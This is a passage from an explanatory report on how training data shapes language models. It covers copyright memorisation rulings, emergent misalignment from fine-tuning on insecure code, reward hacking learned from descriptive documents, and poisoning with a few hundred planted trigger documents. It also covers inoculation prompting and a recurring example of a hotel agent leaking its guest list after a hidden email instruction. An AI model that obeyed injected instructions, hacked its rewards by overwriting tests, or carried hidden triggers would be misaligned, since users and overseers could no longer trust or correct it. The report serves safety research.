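In London, the High Court had decided *Getty Images v Stability AI* on 4 November. Getty, a picture agency, argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The judge held that an infringing copy must at some point have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work, and that this model never had, according to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*. By then Getty had dropped its copyright claim about the training, because the evidence placed it outside the UK, and its claim about the images the model produced, because Stability had agreed to block the prompts in question, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December, and Getty took the infringing-copy question to the Court of Appeal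 in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026 in a case GEMA brought against Suno, a company whose model generates songs. It held that a stored work is a copy even if users never see it, provided a simple open-ended prompt can retrieve all of it, as Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* reports. The judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some detail, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Suno has said it will appeal.

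An EU-wide answer may not come soon. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026 in *Like Company v Google*, the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), he advised the court not to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on articles from Like Company, a Hungarian publisher. His opinion does not bind the court, which has yet to rule.

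The rulings disagree more about what the law should call a copy than about the technology. The extraction studies make it hard to deny that some models hold some texts in recoverable form. But the cases also differed, because GEMA could show that ordinary requests reproduced the lyrics, while the London court had no live copyright claim about outputs before it. The question matters to developers because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, US courts can order the destruction of infringing material, which could include a model.

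Copyright protects the wording of a text, not the facts it reports. *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026) reports that Szpunar also drew this distinction. In a text about weapons, the facts are usually the dangerous part, so a court's finding that a model holds no copy of the text would offer little reassurance.

### From novels to attack records

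A record that appears once in pretraining will most likely not come back word for word, although nobody can promise this for a particular record. The hotel's log may appear in the training data once, so a model is less likely to recite it than *Harry Potter*, since people quote, excerpt and repost popular novels all over the internet. Repetition is one of the factors known to make memorisation more likely, and Chang and colleagues found that the effect of a single passage partly fades. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* reports prior estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

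Some records are repeated, however. A malicious prompt that works may spread through forums, research papers and public test sets. The hotel could also repeat records itself by fine-tuning on a small set of logs for several passes. Or it could use software that saves the whole conversation again after every step, so that one email appears dozens of times in a single log.

The standard test also misses some of the important details in a log. A guest's phone number might take up only ten tokens. At an average probability of 0.9 per token, the model would produce it in full about 35% of the time (0.9^10), compared with 0.5% for a 50-token passage. A model could therefore reproduce none of the long passages tested and still leak a phone number. Longer prompts would also help whoever wrote the malicious email, since that person already has the opening of the log. A text that appeared once won't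 show the jump from 12.5% to 80% seen for *Beloved*, but a longer prompt would probably still raise the rate.

A model can learn dangerous facts without keeping anyone's wording. When Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on *A Game of Thrones*, they recovered 0% of the novel by their measure, yet the model wrote scenes with the right characters in much the right situation. The team did not study these scenes systematically, and 0% does not prove that the model had memorised nothing. The same thing could happen with the household manual's warning about poisonous gas. Hundreds of other pages word that warning differently, and a model can learn which products not to mix without being able to recite any of them. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* notes that most studies of memorisation look for literal or nearly literal overlap, which would miss this kind of learning.

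The same gap limits what a developer can achieve by removing duplicates from the training data. Repetition is one of the main causes of verbatim recall, so deduplication is a sensible way to reduce it. But deduplication usually keeps one copy of each text, and it can leave every page that states the same fact in different words. If 500 websites have copied one page about a poison and 20 others describe the poison independently, removing exact duplicates leaves 21 pages. The model may no longer be able to recite the copied page, but it can still learn the same facts from those 21 pages. To check whether knowledge has fallen along with recall, the developer would need a test of knowledge such as WMDP as well as an extraction test. Removing the remaining pages would require a filter that selects by subject.

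Low recall of training text is more reassuring about privacy than about an agent's behaviour. An agent can become more willing to obey hidden instructions without memorising a single sentence of the email it learned this from, and an extraction test would not detect the change.

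## Harmful examples that change behaviour beyond their subject

Training can change a model's behaviour on subjects that its examples never mention. In the best-known case, reported in February 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security holes. The model then gave violent advice and praised Nazi ideology in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when it acts against the intentions of the people who develop and use it, for example by deceiving or harming them.

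### Insecure code and its controls

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment in full. The training set contained 6,000 requests for coding help, none of which mentioned security. Each came with a response that consisted only of code with a vulnerability. As expected, after fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

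The researchers then asked the model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm and separately for coherence, so that incoherent answers wouldn't count as harmful. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In one answer, the fine-tuned model suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

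To find out what caused this, the team trained comparison models on other data. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. Models the team fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned either. The insecure-code models typically still refused such requests, so a test that only counts refusals would have missed the problem.

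The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the request so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for example to teach a class about security. The resulting models did not show similar misalignment, so the content of the code can't be a sufficient cause. A helpful assistant would write vulnerable code for a class, but in the original data the assistant gives it, without saying so, to someone who asked for working software and has no reason to suspect anything. Betley and colleagues hypothesise that the model generalises from the intent that the response implies. To do this, the model doesn't need intentions of its own, only to have learned what sort of writer would give such a response to such a request.

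A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the lesson version may have changed the model less. GPT-4o was probably already more likely to write vulnerable code when a user asked for it, so training had less to change. But the models trained to comply with harmful requests also changed a good deal without becoming broadly misaligned, so the amount of change is unlikely to explain the whole result.

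Training examples can make a model misaligned without containing anything dangerous. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences, then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned a model on 14,927 of the sequences. Numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, appeared often. The fine-tuned model became misaligned, most strongly when a question had the same format as the training data. Number sequences produced without the evil instruction had almost no such effect. Other researchers reached misalignment rates of up to 40% by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions for extreme sports. Fine-tuning can also create a backdoor, where the misalignment appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, so a test without the trigger would miss it.

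The implied-intent hypothesis suggests that the effect of training on the hotel agent's logs depends on how the agent comes across in them. An agent that sends out the guest list because of a line in white text looks gullible, and training on that log might make a model more gullible in other tasks. If the agent volunteers the list, it looks malicious, and the model might become more malicious elsewhere. The experiments with code and advice don't test this directly.

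Harmless examples in the same training set offer some protection. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the work with other data and training methods. Betley and colleagues report that, in this study, emergent misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75% of the examples. Wang and colleagues also reversed a model's misalignment by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless samples.

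### Describing misconduct without demonstrating it

A model trained on insecure code practises bad behaviour, whereas the story of the robot vacuum cleaner that hides dust under the rug only describes it. In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether description is enough to change a model's behaviour. Their paper, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, is about earning a high score while defeating the purpose of the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model that has to write a program might overwrite the test that grades it.

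The team had a Claude model write two large collections of documents, one in which Claude often hacks its rewards and one in which it never does. Both discuss reward hacking at length, but neither contains a worked example. The researchers continued training several pretrained models on one collection or the other and then gave them tasks that invited reward hacking. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first collection and fell to 3.5% after the second. In Haiku, a small Claude model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first and fell to 2.9% after the second. One of the other models showed no increase, and the researchers don't know why.

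Serious misconduct remained rare. After minimal post-training that rewarded only the format of answers, the Haiku model trained on the first collection tried to overwrite the grading test in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither collection.

More realistic post-training removed most of the harm. Attempts to overwrite the test fell to zero or nearly zero, and the increase in deception disappeared in all but one version, where deceptive reasoning remained at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some were too small to be sure of. In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues first trained models to be helpful, which left very little reasoning about rewards, and then put them in an artificial setting that rewarded hacking. All of them hacked more, and those that had trained on the first collection reasoned about rewards substantially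 more often. Models that behave well after post-training may therefore still differ in ways that later training can bring out.

*consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who publish descriptions of how AI could go wrong may make those outcomes more likely. If so, the hotel should hesitate before publishing a report on how its agent leaked the guest list. But Hu and colleagues, who describe their work as preliminary, saw most of the change over the first 59 million tokens of text devoted to one behaviour. A single report among billions of web pages would give a model far less exposure to the behaviour.

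### Pretraining on text about AI

Hu and colleagues trained models on their documents after pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model had the ordinary data mixture. For another, they filtered out most text about AI using a list of terms that flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. For others, they added about 1% more data, made up of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave either badly or well when the stakes are high.

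The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The team wrote thousands of documents for each of 2,671 questions and held back the remaining 1,503 to see whether the effect carried over to them. The table gives the share of bad choices.

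| Text about AI in the training data | Base model, questions covered by the documents | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, covered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Extra misaligned AI, throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Extra misaligned AI, only at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Extra aligned AI, throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
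| Extra aligned AI, only at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

A model that picks at random would make the bad choice half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% brings the model only to about chance. On the held-out questions, the rate did not rise. The results for documents added at the end of training are much stronger evidence that bad descriptions can do harm, since 74% is a clear preference for the bad action. Those models trained on only a tenth as much synthetic text as the models that received it throughout, so adding the documents late made up for the smaller amount.

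Post-training reduced the differences without removing them. Every model received the same fine-tuning and preference tuning, and the one with extra aligned text still made less than half as many bad choices as the ordinary model. Even the model trained on misaligned text throughout made fewer bad choices than the ordinary one, 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour can make it easier for later training to target. Misaligned text that came only at the end did not have this effect. Each condition is a single training run, so chance may also have played a part.

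The good documents closely resembled the questions the team had written them about, which probably helped. When the researchers instead used fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the improvement was much smaller. They suspect that stories devote too many words to plot and scenery, or that models of this size can't apply a lesson from a riverboat story to a crisis in an AI laboratory. Extra aligned text also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment, and it lowered their scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points.

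Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked better than removing text about AI from the corpus. This is encouraging for developers who worry about alarming stories on the internet, because writing new documents is easier than finding every old one.

### A few hundred documents among billions of tokens

The synthetic documents in that study made up about 1% of the training data, a larger share than an attacker could hope to plant through the web. Researchers had often assumed that an attack would need a fixed percentage of the data and so become harder as models grew. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens.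 To each training set they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

Using 250 documents worked at every model size, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. That model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text did not protect it.

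Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a narrow outcome, because they could measure it straight after pretraining by checking whether the model's text became far less predictable once the phrase appeared. The result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to deceive people or help with weapons. But they found the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples when they taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned chatbots to accept harmful requests that contained the phrase. For one chatbot, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. They did not test whether any of the effects planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training.

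This seems to conflict with the finding that insecure code must make up at least 75% of the examples to cause emergent misalignment. One likely reason is that a rare phrase almost never occurs in clean text, so training on clean text does little to remove the model's response to it. Emergent misalignment changes answers to ordinary questions, and harmless examples counteract that change. If this is right, the hotel can't rely on its ordinary mail to dilute a hidden trigger that someone plants in its logs, but that mail does give some protection against a general change in the model's character.

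### Why the change spreads

If training a model on vulnerable code also makes it more likely to advise hiring a hitman, the two behaviours must depend partly on the same weights. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this overlap. Fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. Some questions drew more misaligned answers than others, and the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

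According to one explanation, the shared element is a persona, a general pattern for writing as a certain kind of character. Wang and colleagues looked for it with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity down into recurring patterns called features. Fine-tuning had changed several features, and one that they labelled a "toxic persona" had the most control over emergent misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did similar work on four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and being an assistant. Adjusting a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned one almost back to normal. This is good evidence that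 the features affect behaviour, but calling them a persona is an interpretation.

The implied-intent hypothesis is compatible with this. A persona would explain what changes inside the model, and the intent implied by the examples would determine which persona they strengthen. The control with the security lesson is the best evidence for the hypothesis. But *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports misaligned answers after fine-tuning on data with no harmful intent. A dataset of aesthetic preferences produced 54 misaligned answers among 918 coherent ones (5.88%), and a dataset of scatological preferences produced 47 among 1,039 (4.52%). Another team had previously measured a rate of 4.01% with insecure code. Harmful intent may therefore strengthen the effect without being necessary for it. However, these rates come from different models, and all are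 well below GPT-4o's 20%.

Another explanation is that models imitate characters they have encountered in text. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the features they had identified, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful power. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a blog post, quotes researchers who think pretraining taught their model that reward hacking and misalignment go together. Inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, reduced the spread of misalignment. The experiments with descriptions of AI also fit this explanation, since the models came to behave more like the AI described.

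Imitation doesn't easily explain some of the other results, though. If models copied whichever characters appeared in their training data, admirable AI companions in novels should have helped more than they did, and a model trained on plenty of good examples should have resisted emergent misalignment better. The evidence from villain stories also shows only what the features respond to. Testing whether the stories cause the misalignment would require pretraining a model without them and then fine-tuning it on insecure code. If the misalignment spread just as far, the stories would not be necessary for it.

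Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the rival explanations lead to different predictions but are based on experiments that used different models, data and training methods. Nobody yet knows which explanation predicts best when all are tested under the same conditions.

### Replications and their limits

Many groups have produced emergent misalignment, and Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model with no post-training, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-4o or of safety training. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets and tested them with 3,202 items on eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no misalignment. Two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could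 misbehave in quite different ways, so a particular model's behaviour is hard to predict from that rate alone.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Turner and colleagues that in two families of open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, the original method of fine-tuning on insecure code changed behaviour beyond coding only in versions specialised for programming. Fine-tuning on bad advice caused such changes more easily. So even if flawed code doesn't change a general model's wider behaviour, flawed advice still might.

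Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights by training it on risky financial advice, then tried to reverse it with safe advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to be enough, and the model stayed safe even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They studied only one model, but the result is a reason for caution about claims that a little good data repairs the damage, including Wang and colleagues' claim based on a few hundred samples.

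Some of the uncertainty comes from the usual test, which has only eight questions. One asks how to make a quick buck, and a model trained on risky financial advice may answer it badly without having generalised beyond finance. Domingues and colleagues exclude questions that overlap with the training subject. They cite work showing that the misalignment rate for the same answers can change substantially with a different judge or threshold. A fine-tuned model may also give a harmful answer because it has become less competent.

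Most of the training data is also artificial. Betley and colleagues note that when Wang and colleagues trained models on incorrect answers written by people, the models became broadly misaligned but also tended to become incoherent. Training on real logs might have the same effect. The pretraining studies used models with at most 13 billion weights, and Tice and colleagues' models were too weak for realistic tests with tools and long tasks. These studies may understate the problem in larger models, since Betley and colleagues found more emergent misalignment in stronger ones. But they caution that their questions may not predict whether a model can cause harm in practice. An agent that says AI should rule the world might still handle a booking correctly, so the hotel would have to test its bookings separately from its stated views.

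## Harmful examples taught with a label, a warning or a correct response

In the experiments with insecure code, nothing in the training data explained why the assistant gave such bad responses. A developer who wants to keep harmful examples can add a correct response, a lesson, a label or an instruction that accounts for the bad conduct, in the hope that the model learns what bad conduct looks like without adopting it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) argued in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that undesirable text should stay in the training data, because removing it makes models less capable and can make them less robust.

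The hotel whose agent emailed out the guest list could apply each technique to its log:

| Technique | What the agent's model trains on | What the hotel does when the agent is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response (refusal or adversarial training) | The email, followed by a reply that answers the guest's question and reports the hidden line | Nothing extra |
| Lesson | An article that explains how the email misled the agent and why sending the list was wrong | Nothing extra |
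| Label (conditional training) | The original log, with a marker for "bad" in front of it | Puts the marker for "good" in front of every task |
| Instruction (inoculation prompting) | The original log, with an added instruction to obey any command in an email | Leaves the instruction out |

A correct response or a lesson never trains the model to send the list, whereas a label or an instruction trains it to do so in a context that the hotel then avoids. Labels and instructions save work because nobody has to write a better response, but they depend on the model not carrying the behaviour over to the contexts the hotel does use.

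### Correct responses to known attacks

In refusal training and adversarial training, the developer also includes ordinary requests with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The model may still learn to resist only the attacks it trained on, as the earlier example of white text suggests.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) tests whether a defence carries over from one kind of attack to others. The defence adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. After training on plainly worded harmful requests alone, the model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, about the same as after training on three kinds of attack together (96.6%). It rejected 98.3% after training only on hand-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards) and 97.2% after training only on requests with computer-optimised strings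 of text.

Every version also refused between 10% and 11.5% of the requests in a test of needless refusals. That test presumably uses harmless questions that sound dangerous, because the same models accepted at least 97% of benign requests. If so, a pharmacist who often asks about poisons would be refused more often than most users.

These results suggest that the defence responds to the harmful request itself, not just its wording. But standard adversarial training works differently and may carry over less well, and a defence that does well on average can still fail often against one kind of attack. The hotel's problem is also harder because sending the guest list is right when the manager asks for it, so the agent can't recognise the attack by its subject.

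Further training can also weaken refusals. For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model with 1.7 billion weights on ordinary web text and then fine-tuned it on a mixture that included refusals. It complied with few of the harmful requests in standard tests. After they fine-tuned it again on school mathematics, its compliance rate almost quadrupled, to 38.8%. Customers who fine-tune a model for innocent reasons could therefore weaken its refusals by accident.

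### Harmful text rewritten as lessons

Maini and colleagues tried to make safe behaviour last by starting in pretraining. They used classifiers to score web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). A language model rewrote documents scored 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations that put the material in context. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. Documents scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. The team also turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

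The researchers added the parts one at a time. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after refusal training and the mathematics fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Share of harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 documents and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
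| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags on harmful text | About 8% |

The model pretrained only on safe documents did worse than the one pretrained on everything. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. That may be right, but the gap is only five points, and the safe subset was also less varied. The fall from 43.8% to 20.0% is stronger evidence that the added text helped, but it doesn't show that the harmful source material mattered. Tice and colleagues improved models' choices by adding stories of well-behaved AI to pretraining, so a large amount of new text about good conduct might have worked as well here. A comparison with the same quantity of moral lessons written from scratch would show whether the harmful source material made a difference.

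The paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness through needless refusals, but its test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects showed no such loss.

### Labels for good and bad text

The tags in the last row of the table are a form of conditional training, which Korbak and colleagues had tested two years earlier. They used a classifier to label each sentence of the pretraining data, or each line of code, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They then trained the model on the marked text in the usual way. When they used the model, they started each text with the "good" marker.

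Ordinary pretraining teaches a model the whole mixture of text:

p(text) = p(good) · p(text | good) + p(bad) · p(text | bad)

Conditional training teaches the model good and bad text separately, so the developer can ask for p(text | good) alone. The result depends on how accurately the classifier labels the text. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 sentences are insulting, and that the classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones. The text marked "good" then contains 10 insulting sentences out of 890. A model that imitated this text perfectly would be insulting 1.1% of the time, compared with 10% for a model that imitated all 1,000 sentences.

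In very small models, with 124 million weights, conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also reduced leaks of personal information and violations of a style guide for Python code. Of the five alternatives to ordinary pretraining tested, it offered the best overall balance between reducing these problems and preserving general ability, though filtering did better on the style guide. However, the classifier that marked the training data also scored the results, so toxic text it can't recognise would count as clean.

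Labels appear to work better when they are used from the start of pretraining. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reports that models trained with labels throughout pretraining always resisted adversarial prompts better than models that received them only for the final 330 million tokens. Similarly, Maini and colleagues found that harmful requests succeeded about 8% of the time with tags in pretraining and about 30% with tags only in fine-tuning.

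The team also inserted a single tag at random points in harmful documents, and never in safe ones, so the model learned to predict the tag when a text was turning harmful. While the model writes, the software can keep several possible continuations, check how likely the tag is to come next in each, and discard the half where it is most likely. What the model learned from harmful text therefore helps keep it from writing any.

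### An instruction that accounts for the bad conduct

Two teams published the same technique in October 2025, and both called it inoculation prompting. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, trains the model on the unchanged responses, and leaves the request out after training.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits, but when every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals.

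The arithmetic of training suggests why this works. In the earlier example, the hotel agent's model gave sending the list a probability of 0.7, so training on the raw log pushed that up by 0.3. If an instruction to obey emails has raised the probability to 0.98, the push is only 0.02. The model also makes this small change with the instruction present, so the change may have even less effect when the instruction is absent. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general.

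Their experiments mostly support this. An instruction worked only if it described the unwanted behaviour, and one with similar wording that didn't mention it had no effect. They also trained a model to associate the name Bob with Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same experiment with Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a finding that part of the effect comes from using a fixed prompt during training, whatever its content.

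In experiments on emergent misalignment, using the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced misaligned answers from models trained on insecure code, reward hacking or odd aesthetic preferences. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, so those trained on insecure code kept writing it. The instruction kept them from learning the general character it described.

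Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in the other paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a model can still learn something useful from bad examples. They trained a small Qwen model only on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, probably because the bad programs still taught it correct syntax and how to follow a request.

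The technique requires a developer to know what the bad behaviour is before writing the instruction. Instructions that draw out more of that behaviour before training usually work better, but small changes in wording can matter a great deal. In one of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, an instruction to treat the user's answer as correct became much less effective when its first word changed from "Behave" to "Respond". Two of their six models also became more willing to behave badly when asked to.

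Inoculation is most attractive in reinforcement learning, because nobody can correct each of the model's responses by hand. Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic has also used the technique on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, which cites the company's risk reports. The same paper cites work showing that inoculation protects only partially against reward hacking itself.

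Other papers report mixed results. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated on nearly every task with the instruction present and almost never without it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not inoculate models against emergent misalignment from reward hacking, so such documents may be a poor substitute for an instruction attached to the example. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tests a related kind of label that describes how a response will be evaluated, but its two experiments are small proofs of concept.

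### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

Labels and instructions help a developer separate a trait from the rest of a model's behaviour. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that exposure to harmful examples may help with this even without a label.

A model represents many concepts as directions in its internal activity. It usually has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. For a concept i with a direction vᵢ of length one, the team defined entanglement as the largest overlap with any other concept:

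Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.5, pushing the model's activity one unit away from toxicity also moves it half a unit along another concept's direction. That concept might be useful, such as informal speech. In a toy network, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones, and adding examples reduced the difference. This would explain why more toxic training text could make toxicity easier to remove, since the model would represent it more distinctly.

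The team then pretrained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% of the data. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head. The probes' average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one, and probes on more heads reached high accuracy. This is indirect evidence for the theory, because a probe measures how well a concept can be read from a model's activity, which isn't quite the same as how little that concept overlaps with others.

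The effect on detoxification was much larger. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data, on a toxicity scale from 0 to 100. Steering means shifting the activity of selected heads away from the toxic direction as the model generates text.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
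| Fine-tuning on good responses | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Strong steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fairest comparison considers both toxicity and this damage. Weak steering of the 4chan model produced less toxic text than strong steering of the clean model and did less damage (a loss of 2.65 on ordinary web text, compared with 2.88). With strong steering, automated jailbreaks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean model. Without steering, they succeeded at least 80% of the time on both.

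Above 10% toxic text, the toxicity that remained after steering began to rise again. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right share by experiment. A share that suits a model this small may not suit a large one. The benefit also depends on the later treatment. It was less than two points with ordinary fine-tuning, and anyone who downloads the model and leaves out the steering gets the more toxic version.

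### Cues that bring the behaviour back

The main objection to all these techniques is that they control when a model shows a behaviour without removing the ability behind it, so someone may still be able to draw it out. For example, Dubiński and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to repeat the earlier control experiment, in which users asked for vulnerable code to teach a class. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when the questions were phrased as a request for class materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

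Inoculated models had similar weaknesses. After training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to some innocent prompts, including one that described the model as "maximally truth-seeking". The original model did not give misaligned answers to these prompts.

In another experiment, 90 training examples gave a model Hitler's tastes and biography. Without inoculation, it called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those examples. When the team inoculated it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it almost never called itself Hitler, but it did so nearly every time they put the instruction back. In some training runs, even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the Hitler persona back. A differently worded inoculation left far fewer triggers,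 so developers should not expect these results every time.

Mixing in harmless examples can hide misalignment in the same way. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the usual test, but 22.3% of the time when asked to format its answers as a Python string. The hotel's ordinary mail may therefore keep its agent from giving misaligned answers in most conversations, but not in those that resemble the logs.

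Dubiński and colleagues found two changes to the training data that reduced misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1, with inoculation, to give wrong answers to trivia questions. The original instruction then produced misalignment 11.6% of the time when the model had written the wrong answers itself, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Including written reasoning also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1. Anthropic's reinforcement learning had both features, which may be why inoculation worked well there, though Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. They also report that ordinary safety training in Anthropic's study removed misalignment in chat but left up to 70% of it in some tests of agents.

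*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes an attempt to control the cue by adding a password to the training instruction, then blocking that password during use. It also cites a method that ties bad behaviour to a quarantine marker, though cues close to the marker can reactivate the behaviour. An attacker who writes to the hotel can try many phrasings, so blocking one exact phrase may not be enough. The hotel should at least test its agent on emails that resemble the training logs and the inoculation instruction, because a general safety test could easily miss the problem.

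### Toxic language and weapons knowledge

The objection is more serious for some kinds of knowledge left in the weights than for others. A model needs some knowledge of insults to recognize and avoid them, and a determined user who gets it to write one does little harm, because people can write insults without help. The results on 4chan data are therefore good evidence for keeping some toxic text in pretraining, at least when the developer controls how the model is used.

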